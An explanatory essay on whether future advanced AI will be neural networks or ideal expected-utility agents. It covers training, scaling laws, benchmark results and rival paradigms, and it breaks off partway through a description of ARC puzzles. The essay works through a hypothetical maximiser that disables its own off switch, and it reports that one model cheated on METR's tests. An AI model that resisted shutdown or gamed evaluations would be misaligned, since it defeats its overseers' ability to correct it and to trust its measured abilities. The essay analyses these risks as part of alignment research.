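# Will future advanced AI be neural networks, and is that a safer assumption than expecting ideal agents?

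## The two assumptions, and what makes one more robust than the other

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, especially transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers cannot test these systems, so they have to start with assumptions about them, and those assumptions largely determine which proofs and experiments look worth the effort.

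For years, people usually assumed that advanced AI would fit a mathematical model of an agent, in particular the expected utility maximiser, which assigns a number to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. This assumption made sense when no single way of building AI was clearly ahead, because a theory of ideal agents doesn't depend on how they are built. Then deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, overtook the other approaches, and it became attractive to assume instead that future AI will be a neural network, whatever else is true of it. Some alignment researchers think this assumption is more robust, meaning that it holds in more of the futures people consider plausible. Judging that claim requires a fairly exact account of what each assumption implies.

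### What a neural network is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function (often one that turns negative totals into zero) and passes the result on. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, but they do not write the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of a network that processes images. Its first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into patterns such as faces, without anyone having coded the network to do so.

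Gradient descent sets the weights. In the smallest possible network, a single weight *w* multiplies a single input. If *w* is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 9, the network outputs 6, and the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes, which here is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. It is negative, so raising *w* lowers the error. Gradient descent moves *w* a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.01, *w* becomes 2 + 0.18 = 2.18, the output becomes 6.54 and the error falls to about 6.05. Repeating this moves *w* towards 3, where the error is zero. The step has to be small because a large one can overshoot. With a step size of 0.2, *w* would become 5.6 and the error would grow to about 61.

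Training a large model means doing this to billions of weights at once. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the gradient for every weight by working backwards from the output layer. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A second toy network has two inputs and two weights, and is trained on one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 4. Weights of 2 and 2 fit this example perfectly, and so do weights of 4 and 0, but for new inputs of 1 and 0 the first pair outputs 2 and the second outputs 4. The training data gives no reason to choose either pair. But if both weights start at zero, gradient descent arrives at 2 and 2, because it changes both weights by the same amount at each step. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at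 some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

### Levels of the neural-network assumption

"Neural network" is the widest of several categories that people often confuse. Deep learning covers networks with many layers, almost always trained by gradient descent. The transformer is a type of deep network built around an "attention" mechanism, which gives more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. A large language model (LLM) is a network that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges these in a kind of family tree: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer and the LLM (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chain of thought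 (2024), in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

The narrower categories nest less neatly than the broader ones. Most leading general-purpose models are transformers, but not all, and transformers also process images and speech. The categories "transformer" and "LLM" therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

The forecast that the first transformative AI will be based on deep learning could be right even if the forecast that it will be an LLM is wrong, because it could be a deep network of a design nobody has thought of yet. Two prominent sceptics of LLMs, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, differ on whether deep learning alone could be enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGIs (AIs able to do most human cognitive work) may come from deep learning, though not from LLMs, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something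 else.

Marcus's forecast raises the question of whether a system that combines a neural network with other components counts as "a neural network". Many existing systems are mixtures of this kind. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface and web access, and the program that first beat the best human players at go combined deep networks with a tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long planning document from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) handle this by defining their assumption broadly. They assume that "the current paradigm" will continue, and they define it by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. They also count tools and software wrapped around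 a model as part of the paradigm. None of the three ideas strictly requires a neural network, although deep learning is central to their examples. Assuming that future AI will be neural networks may therefore be different from assuming that the current paradigm will continue.

### What an expected utility maximiser is

Expected utility is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, which on the usual modern reading measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses *A*:

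$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it leaves the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and the walker gets wet, and 10 if it doesn't rain and the walker stays dry with free hands. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

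The advice reverses if the outcomes keep the same order of preference but the numbers change to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The rule therefore requires more than a ranking of outcomes, because its advice depends on how far up the scale from worst to best the middle outcome lies. Leaving the umbrella gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so carrying it is better only if "dry but encumbered" lies more than 0.4 of the way up. It was halfway up in the first version and is a third of the way up in this one.

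The maximiser assumption requires an agent to have a stable utility for every outcome, assign each outcome a probability, and always choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted sum of those utilities. It leaves open what the agent cares about, such as charity or lavish dinners, and what it runs on, such as neurons or hand-written code. The main reason to expect capable systems to be maximisers is a family of theorems that derive expected utility maximisation from conditions on preferences, but philosophers dispute whether even a perfectly rational agent must maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists four sources of trouble (infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion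 to risk) and alternative theories that try to handle them better. For example, a risk-averse agent might take a certain 4 over a coin flip between 0 and 10, even though the flip has an expected utility of 5 and the numbers already reflect how much the agent cares about each outcome.

### Three meanings of "agent"

Engineers now mostly use "agent" for a type of software. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model requests an action, such as a web search, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. Agreement on this definition is recent and incomplete. Willison had earlier crowdsourced 211 definitions of the word, which an LLM sorted into 13 groups, and *The Term 'Agent'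 Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) objects that definitions centred on LLMs leave out much of the agent research in AI.

In safety research, an agent is more often a system that pursues goals, whatever software it runs on. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If an electrician rewired a house so that the switch marked "heat" cooled it, a resident who wanted warmth would soon reach for the other switch, while a simple thermostat would keep flipping the old one as the house got colder. By this rough standard, the resident is an agent but the thermostat, taken by itself, is not. Agency in this sense can also come in degrees. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes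 measuring it by how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it can proceed without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first approach fails.

Decision theorists use "agent" to mean a mathematical object with beliefs, preferences and a rule for choosing. The standard example is the expected utility maximiser.

Something can be an agent in one of these senses but not in the others. An LLM that files expense claims through a web browser is an agent in Willison's sense even if it gives up as soon as the website changes. A fox pursues goals well but runs no software. Neither needs to have one consistent set of utilities behind its choices. So the prediction that future AI will be agents is safe in the engineers' sense, where it has already come true, but contested in the mathematician's sense.

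### The argument for neural networks as the middle ground

The case for building alignment research on the neural-network assumption starts from a trade-off. The more a researcher assumes about future systems, the more she can prove or measure about them, but each added assumption may be false, and a false one can invalidate her conclusions. Shah and colleagues, as developers, face the same choice. Some safety methods could give general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are ad hoc and unpolished but available sooner.

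Trial and error on existing models is at one end of this trade-off. Developers find a technique that makes the current chatbot behave, such as reinforcement learning on human ratings or training against a written list of principles, and hope it will keep working. The fear is that such techniques will work up to a certain level of capability and then suddenly fail, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the "sharp left turn". Relying on them means assuming that future systems will be like the LLMs of 2023, which is too strong an assumption, according to this argument.

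Agent foundations, at the other end, is the study of agents in general. Early researchers in the field often assumed little more than that a system would maximise expected utility. Later researchers accepted that no physical system can do this perfectly, but they still assumed almost nothing about how future systems would work inside. Assuming only that future systems will be agents of some kind seems too little to go on, because it seems very hard to align a system while ignoring nearly every detail of it. Agent foundations has so far helped more with framing the problem than with solving it.

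Assuming that advanced AI will be neural networks is a proposed middle ground between expecting it to behave like present systems and expecting it to be an ideal agent. Future systems may behave very differently from present ones and still share their low-level design. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will fit expected utility or any similar formalism. They disagree less about whether it will be neural networks, especially if transformative AI comes soon.

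The assumption that future AI will be neural networks is also useful because it narrows the form a solution to alignment can take. If gradient descent produces the system, the solution has to be a training set-up, meaning a choice of architecture, data and reward. Training also brings the problem of inner misalignment, in which a network does well in training but acquires a goal other than the one its developers wanted. The network with two weights showed a simple version of this problem, since fitting its training example perfectly did not determine its behaviour on a new input. A good enough understanding of inductive bias might help developers get the utility function they want into a machine, which a theorem about what that function ought to be cannot do. If there are general laws of how neural networks learn, people can look for them in the networks that exist now, and the science of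 deep learning is doing so. *Quick Paper Review*, which discusses a paper that predicts a scientific theory of deep learning, relays evidence that different architectures seem to learn similar representations.

The argument explicitly depends on general laws of this kind existing and on neural networks being the route to AGI. No one claims that the science of deep learning will reveal what an ideal utility function would contain.

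On tractability, the essay *Agent foundations* replies that experiments on existing models are of no use for its purpose, because those models do not display powerful agency, the phenomenon it sets out to understand. This reply has some force. A law that holds for every network trained so far helps with a sharp left turn only if it also holds for much more capable networks. The assumption that future AI will be a neural network does not guarantee that, so the researcher has to assume it separately.

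### Where the comparison slips

One part of the argument has held up. A plan that depended on how a 2023 chatbot behaved would have needed rewriting within about two years, but a plan that depended only on AI being neural networks would not. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from further training after the first stage and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training.

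The comparison with ideal agents is weaker, partly because both assumptions can be true at once. The neural network assumption is about what a system is made of, and the ideal agent assumption is about how it chooses, so either can also hold without the other.

| | Choices fit expected utility | Choices do not fit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Neural network** | A network that estimates the chance of winning for every move in a board game and plays the move with the highest estimate (approximately, and only within the game) | A chatbot whose preference between two options flips when the user lists them in the other order |
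| **Not a neural network** | A ten-line program that works out the umbrella problem and prints the better act | Hand-written tax software that applies fixed rules and compares no outcomes |

With all four cells occupied, logic alone cannot say which assumption is the more probable. Only evidence about future systems can.

Whenever one claim entails another, the entailed claim is at least as probable. Every expected utility maximiser is an agent of some kind, so "it will be an agent of some kind" cannot be less likely than "it will maximise expected utility", and is probably much more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to agents of some kind, 0.8 to neural networks and 0.5 to expected utility maximisers. For that person, neural networks are a more robust assumption than maximisers but a less robust one than agents. Disagreement about expected utility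 therefore shows at most that assuming maximisers is risky, not that every high-level description of future AI is riskier than "neural network". Results in agent foundations that require only an agent of some kind rest on the more probable assumption.

The argument depends on this ordering. "Neural networks" can be the middle ground only if it assumes more than "agents of some kind" does, and by the argument's own trade-off, assuming more is less safe. If the proposal is to *add* neural networks to the assumption of agency, the combination cannot be safer than agency alone. With the figures above, the probability that a system is both an agent and a neural network is between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 0.9 for agency alone. Assuming neural networks is therefore more robust only than assuming expected utility maximisers in the full mathematical sense.

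An assumption has to be informative as well as robust, meaning that researchers can prove or measure a lot from it. "Future AI will consist of atoms" is about as robust as an assumption can be, but almost nothing useful for alignment follows from it. How informative an assumption is depends on the research question.

Suppose a maximiser can disable its off switch. It assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to everything else, and it expects to finish with probability 0.9 if it disables the switch and 0.5 if it leaves the switch alone. Disabling the switch has an expected utility of 9, against 5 for leaving it alone, so the maximiser disables it. This prediction requires only a short calculation and no knowledge of how the machine was built, but it depends heavily on the utilities, which a real developer would not know. A developer who knows only that a system is a neural network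 can't predict what it would do about its off switch. But she does know that it has weights she can copy and inspect, that she can run the same network on a thousand test cases, and that more gradient descent can change what it does. The formula for expected utility doesn't explain how a goal got into the system or how to replace it.

Robustness is therefore no evidence of informativeness, or vice versa. How likely an assumption is to fail also doesn't determine how much damage its failure would do. Shah and colleagues consider two ways their own assumption could be false. If progress within the current paradigm stalls before AI becomes severely dangerous, much of their research loses its relevance, but much of the need for it also disappears. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, capabilities may keep rising while many of their plans no longer apply, and they write that they would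 have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

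## The case that transformative AI will be neural networks

A plan that depends on neural networks fails if transformative AI is first built with some other method. People who think this is unlikely have several separate reasons. Some of these reasons support the view that it will be built with today's deep learning, while others support only the broader view that it will be some kind of neural network.

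### Methods that can use more computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that improve with more computation eventually outperform methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, while the falling price of computation lets general methods keep improving.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs beat top Go players by combining search with a learned estimate of how good each position was. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then improved on those methods with even less built-in knowledge.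 Vision researchers used to write code that looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes. Deep networks do much better with little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had only moved elsewhere. Engineers chose convolution so that a network would recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture, and people still pick the architecture, the training regime and the labels. He gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He argued that no person would do that, because stop signs are red, and that teaching a network about colour through millions of labelled pictures is just another way of building knowledge in. He also objected to the amount of power used, since a self-driving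 car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

Brooks is right that the human contribution did not vanish, but this only slightly weakens the forecast, because a neural network with a carefully designed architecture is still a neural network. Sutton's own examples weaken it more. Learning played only a small part in the 1997 chess program, and the statistical methods that first won in speech recognition were hidden Markov models, which are not neural networks. Sutton names both search and learning as methods that scale, so a program that found its answers by searching through billions of other programs would also fit the bitter lesson. The bitter lesson favors methods that use a lot of computation, and forecasting neural networks specifically requires evidence that networks in particular keep improving as they grow.

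### Scaling laws

That evidence comes mainly from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's error from the resources that went into it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and about 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes their way of fitting the formula as still widely used. The formula is

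$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens and *L* is the loss, the network's average error at predicting the next token. *E* is the error that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra error from having a finite network and finite data.

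Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published plot and fitted the constants again. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. With 20 tokens for every weight, which is roughly the best ratio on their estimate, the formula gives these losses:

| Weights | Tokens | Error from finite size | Error from finite data | Predicted loss |
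|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.173 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Each row takes about 100 times as much computation as the row above it, because training computation grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. At the three losses, the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, 14% and 15%, and the floor corresponds to about 16%.

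A formula like this lets developers estimate how well a larger network will perform before they pay to train it. Hoffmann's team used their results to choose the size of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model several times larger than the networks they had used to fit the formula.

The table also shows diminishing returns. The first hundredfold increase in computation cuts the loss by 0.199 and the second by 0.088. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) makes the general point that improvement has to slow as the loss nears its floor. The constants also warrant some caution, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and that its results implied about 70 tokens per weight, while the team's other two methods implied about 20.

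A more serious difficulty is that people care about loss only as a guide to what models can do, and Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that it can fall smoothly while performance on a particular task rises, levels off or gets worse. They trained a neural network on the records of openly available models to predict task performance directly. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the accuracy that well-trained models can reach with a given amount of initial training computation. This limit stayed fairly stable over time on four of six tasks, even though models with similar computation can differ a good deal from one another.

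So neural networks reliably predict better when trained with more computation, and they often perform better on tasks that someone has already defined. Scaling laws don't show what level of performance would be transformative, or whether networks will reach it before funding runs out.

### What networks could do by 2026

Test results give more direct evidence. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) puts the best score at its launch in July 2025 at about 5%. In September 2026 the newsletter Latent Space reported 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because Epoch AI issued a corrected set of 43 problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026) in an update that dealt with errors in 42%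 of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can hardly explain such a large rise, but the exact difference between the scores doesn't mean much.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks drawn mostly from software and research engineering. It then finds a model's horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and the later Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. METR then corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

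The test no longer measures newer models well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, reports METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. METR could give no robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also cautions that METR may measure a model late or skip it.

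A sceptic can fairly object that we should expect trained networks to do best on problems with checkable answers and neatly specified programming tasks. Results also depend on the surrounding software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Although these results do not show that networks can do most of the work in an economy, they make it hard to argue that networks can only recognise pictures and finish sentences. Every model on METR's list is a neural network.

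### The brain as an existence proof

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes the human brain as his main reason for expecting neural networks in AGI, since the brain is one itself and has general intelligence. He thinks AGI will probably use deep learning in particular, which isn't exactly how the brain works but seems a reasonable way to emulate the brain's learning on computer hardware.

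The human brain shows that a network of simple connected units can be generally intelligent. There is no comparable proof that hand-written rules can produce general intelligence.

However, brains do not appear to learn the way today's neural networks do. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) contrasts backpropagation, which adjusts the whole network based on the error at its output, with learning in the brain, where each connection changes in response to local activity. Researchers still do not understand well how these local changes combine to produce useful learning. Hooker also notes that people learn from far fewer labelled examples and keep old skills while picking up new ones, whereas a network trained on new data often loses what it had learned before. She adds that the brain's roughly 85 billion neurons run on about as much power as an electric shaver.

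A network's behaviour depends on its weights, not on how it got them, so the brain's own learning rule doesn't matter if gradient descent can find weights that do the same job. But the brain is no evidence that gradient descent *will* find such weights. Nor is it evidence that networks will produce transformative AI before other approaches do, just as birds showed that flight was possible but not that the first successful aeroplanes would flap their wings.

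The brain is good evidence that some neural network could have transformative capabilities, but much weaker evidence that today's training methods will produce one. This difference matters to alignment researchers because a plan to correct an AI's goals with more gradient descent might no longer work if future systems learned by local updates.

### Chips, software and money

Even if several methods could lead to transformative AI, neural networks start with an advantage because many of their calculations can run in parallel. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, and none of them has to wait for another to finish. The whole operation is called a matrix multiplication, and a chip that does thousands of multiplications at once completes it far faster than one that does them in sequence.

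Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning, which was held back for decades by losing this lottery. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1960s and had combined it with deep convolutional networks by 1989, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. Hooker attributes much of the delay to the general-purpose processors of the time, which ran out of memory bandwidth on networks with many layers. Researchers then found that graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, were very good at matrix multiplication. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

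Today's hardware favours neural networks. When Hooker wrote, a new generation of chips took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, which made commercial sense only if people would keep using the chips for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on matrix multiplication, which they know people will still need. This can put even unusual neural networks at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips tuned for standard deep learning. A method that needed a new kind of chip would start several years behind. Training a leading model also takes a huge number of specialised chips, and whoever has bought them has a strong reason to keep using them.

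Hooker meant this as a warning that researchers try cheap and convenient methods first, whether or not those methods will work. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems of explicit rules and facts, and the programming languages LISP and Prolog suited that work very well. Deep learning overtook symbolic AI even though symbolic AI had the tools, the training courses and the field's best researchers.

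For a forecast about the *first* transformative AI, though, being tried first matters a lot. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.8 chance that neural networks can reach transformative AI at all. If they can, their chance of getting there before any rival might be 0.7 if every method had equally good chips and software, and 0.95 with the lead they have. That lead raises the overall probability from 0.56 to 0.76. No lead could raise it above 0.8, because a lead only helps if neural networks can reach transformative AI.

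The hardware argument also partly conflicts with the brain argument, because it favours the networks that present chips run well, which are those trained by gradient descent. Hooker expected chips modelled more closely on the brain to struggle for funding because they have no immediate commercial use.

### New designs inside the same class

Since 2012, when deep convolutional networks made their breakthrough in image recognition, new designs have been further kinds of neural network rather than the "new paradigm" that people often expect to replace them. Recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a running summary of it, gave way to transformers after 2017. Both are neural networks, and developers train both by gradient descent.

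Developers are now changing attention, the transformer's central mechanism. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons and a text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion. The model also has to store an entry for every token it has read. Sparse attention reduces the computation by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. Linear attention and state-space layers compress everything so far into a summary of fixed size, which takes less computation and memory, but the model can no longer look up an individual token. Many designs are hybrids that combine these approaches. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 releases from 14 families of models and found that designs have become more varied over time, with a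 growing number of hybrids. They also compared 11 of the strongest models with publicly available weights and found that looking up individual tokens still plays a role.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the transformer but compresses its store of earlier tokens. With a million tokens of text, the larger version needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs and 10% of the storage for earlier tokens. The model also connects its layers differently and was trained with a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Like most of its rivals, it is a mixture of experts, which means it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The larger version therefore uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token.

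Other developers have moved further from the original design. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with three linear-attention layers for every standard one, which needs about a quarter of the memory and computation of a model with only standard attention layers. The design changed so much that only about 2.3% of the new model's weights could be initialized from its predecessor. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models made mainly of state-space and mixture-of-experts layers, with only a few attention layers, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion weights.

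Training methods have changed much less. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA first trained its hybrids to imitate the predictions of larger networks, then used worked examples and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek again redesigned much of the architecture for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), splitting the transformer into two halves and adding a separate memory module of 196 billion weights, but the later stages of training involve "no algorithmic innovation", according to its report. Companies that keep their weights private disclose less. Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped", an unconfirmed description that may mean the model uses some of its layers more than once.

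The forecast could fail, because "neural network" is a loose term but does not cover every system that might succeed. A system whose abilities came mainly from rules that people had written, or from a search through explicit programs, would not be a neural network, and systems of explicit rules were once the mainstream of AI. The limits of the evidence are a better reason to doubt the forecast than the looseness of the term. Tan and colleagues surveyed large language models, so they could not have found a successful rival of another kind. Their survey shows that developers can make very large changes and still be building neural networks, but not that this will be true of every future change.

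Even a change from one neural network architecture to another can make a safety tool less useful. For example, a researcher who studies which earlier tokens a model attends to has much less to examine in a state-space layer, though she can still test and retrain the model as before.

### Prosaic AGI

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more modest case in November 2016, before the transformer existed. He defined "prosaic AGI" as AGI that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers would build it with techniques broadly like existing ones and much more computation. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. He thought that there was no convincing argument that it couldn't happen, and that over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches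 that required understanding how to think. He guessed that even in 1990, someone forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work could have given 10–20% to the same cluster of possibilities.

A probability of "more than 10%" is a reason to prepare for prosaic AGI, but not to expect it. Prosaic AGI is also a narrower scenario than AGI built from neural networks. If AGI required a deep new insight about learning, and engineers applied that insight to a large neural network, Christiano's scenario would not have happened, but AGI would still be a neural network.

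Even in that case, he argued, whatever AGI people eventually build will probably use many of the same techniques, so the problems those techniques cause will still need solving. For example, if somebody invents a new method of long-range planning and attaches it to a network trained by gradient descent, the network may still have learned the wrong goal during training, just as it might have without the planner.

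A critic could say that the planner is the dangerous part of the system, and that years of work on the network would not address it. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and thought the only likely route to aligned AI was to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Christiano replied that nobody had come close to proving this, and that most alignment proposals depended only weakly on the details of a system's design.

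He also put a limit on how much a researcher loses by not knowing the details. If the most likely design has a probability of 0.25, a researcher who bets on it will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the answer in advance could make her work at most four times as valuable on average. That average is less reassuring for a technology that may arrive only once. There is a 75% chance that she will have prepared for the wrong design, and how much of her work remains useful then depends on how much the two designs have in common.

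## The case that neural networks, or today's kind, will not be enough

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling up today's systems will produce AGI, including most respondents to a 2025 survey by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Some of these doubters want a new kind of neural network, others want to combine networks with explicit rules and programs, and a few want to do without networks. A critic can therefore be right about LLMs without giving any reason to doubt that future AI will be neural networks.

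### New kinds of neural network

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, September 2026). He favours world models, which predict how a situation will change and how different actions would affect it. His design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out most of the detail. For example, the network should predict where a car approaching a junction will be, but predicting how every leaf on the trees behind it will move would waste effort. A planner can then compare the predicted results of several actions before picking one.

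In 2025, LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system of this kind. It learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then control robot arms in labs that had supplied none of its training data. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer trained by gradient descent, so LeCun's alternative to LLMs is still deep learning.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver argued that the human data used to train LLMs can take AI only so far, and that future agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. An agent that could bake, for example, would find out whether a cake rises instead of only learning what cooks tend to write in recipes. Developers have moved partway towards this by training LLMs with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. However, they normally freeze the weights before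 release, so the model doesn't go on learning from its work.

Continual learning may require changes to gradient descent. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that ordinary deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn when trained on a long series of new tasks. Randomly resetting a few little-used units at a time prevented this. The modified system was still a neural network, but gradient descent no longer made all the changes to its weights.

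In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes forecasts a much bigger shift than the one from recurrent networks to transformers. It would lead to "brain-like AGI", which would invent science and carry out big projects using the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. He means a form of machine learning that nobody has invented yet, rather than a copy of somebody's brain or a network that reproduces the electrical spikes of neurons. It would be a type of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which a model predicts what will happen, an actor chooses what to do and a critic estimates how well things are going. He thinks brain-like AGI will have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games without being given the rules, than with LLMs.

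Byrnes thinks current LLMs get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, and he illustrates this with figures, which he admits are guesses, for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. After learning to predict text, it might succeed 0.1% of the time, and after all its later training, 30% of the time. Learning to predict text would then multiply the chance of success by 10⁴⁷, and the later training would multiply it by only 300. He also admits that the balance could shift as developers do more reinforcement learning. Brain-like AGI would have no imitation stage.

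MuZero uses neural networks, and a successor probably would too. But Byrnes forecasts only machine learning, which also includes methods that don't use neural networks, so under his forecast they are likely but not certain.

### Networks combined with programs

Gary Marcus argues for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules and models of the world. François Chollet has a more specific proposal, in which a neural network guides a search through possible programs. He co-founded the company Ndea in 2025 to develop it. He created the ARC-AGI puzzles, which show how such a system would work.

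Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), explain the format. The solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule. Suppose that in one pair, the first grid contains a blue L-shape and a single red square, while the second contains only the L-shape, mirrored left to right. A system of Chollet's kind could solve the puzzle like this:

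1. It divides the grid into objects, here the L-shape and the square.
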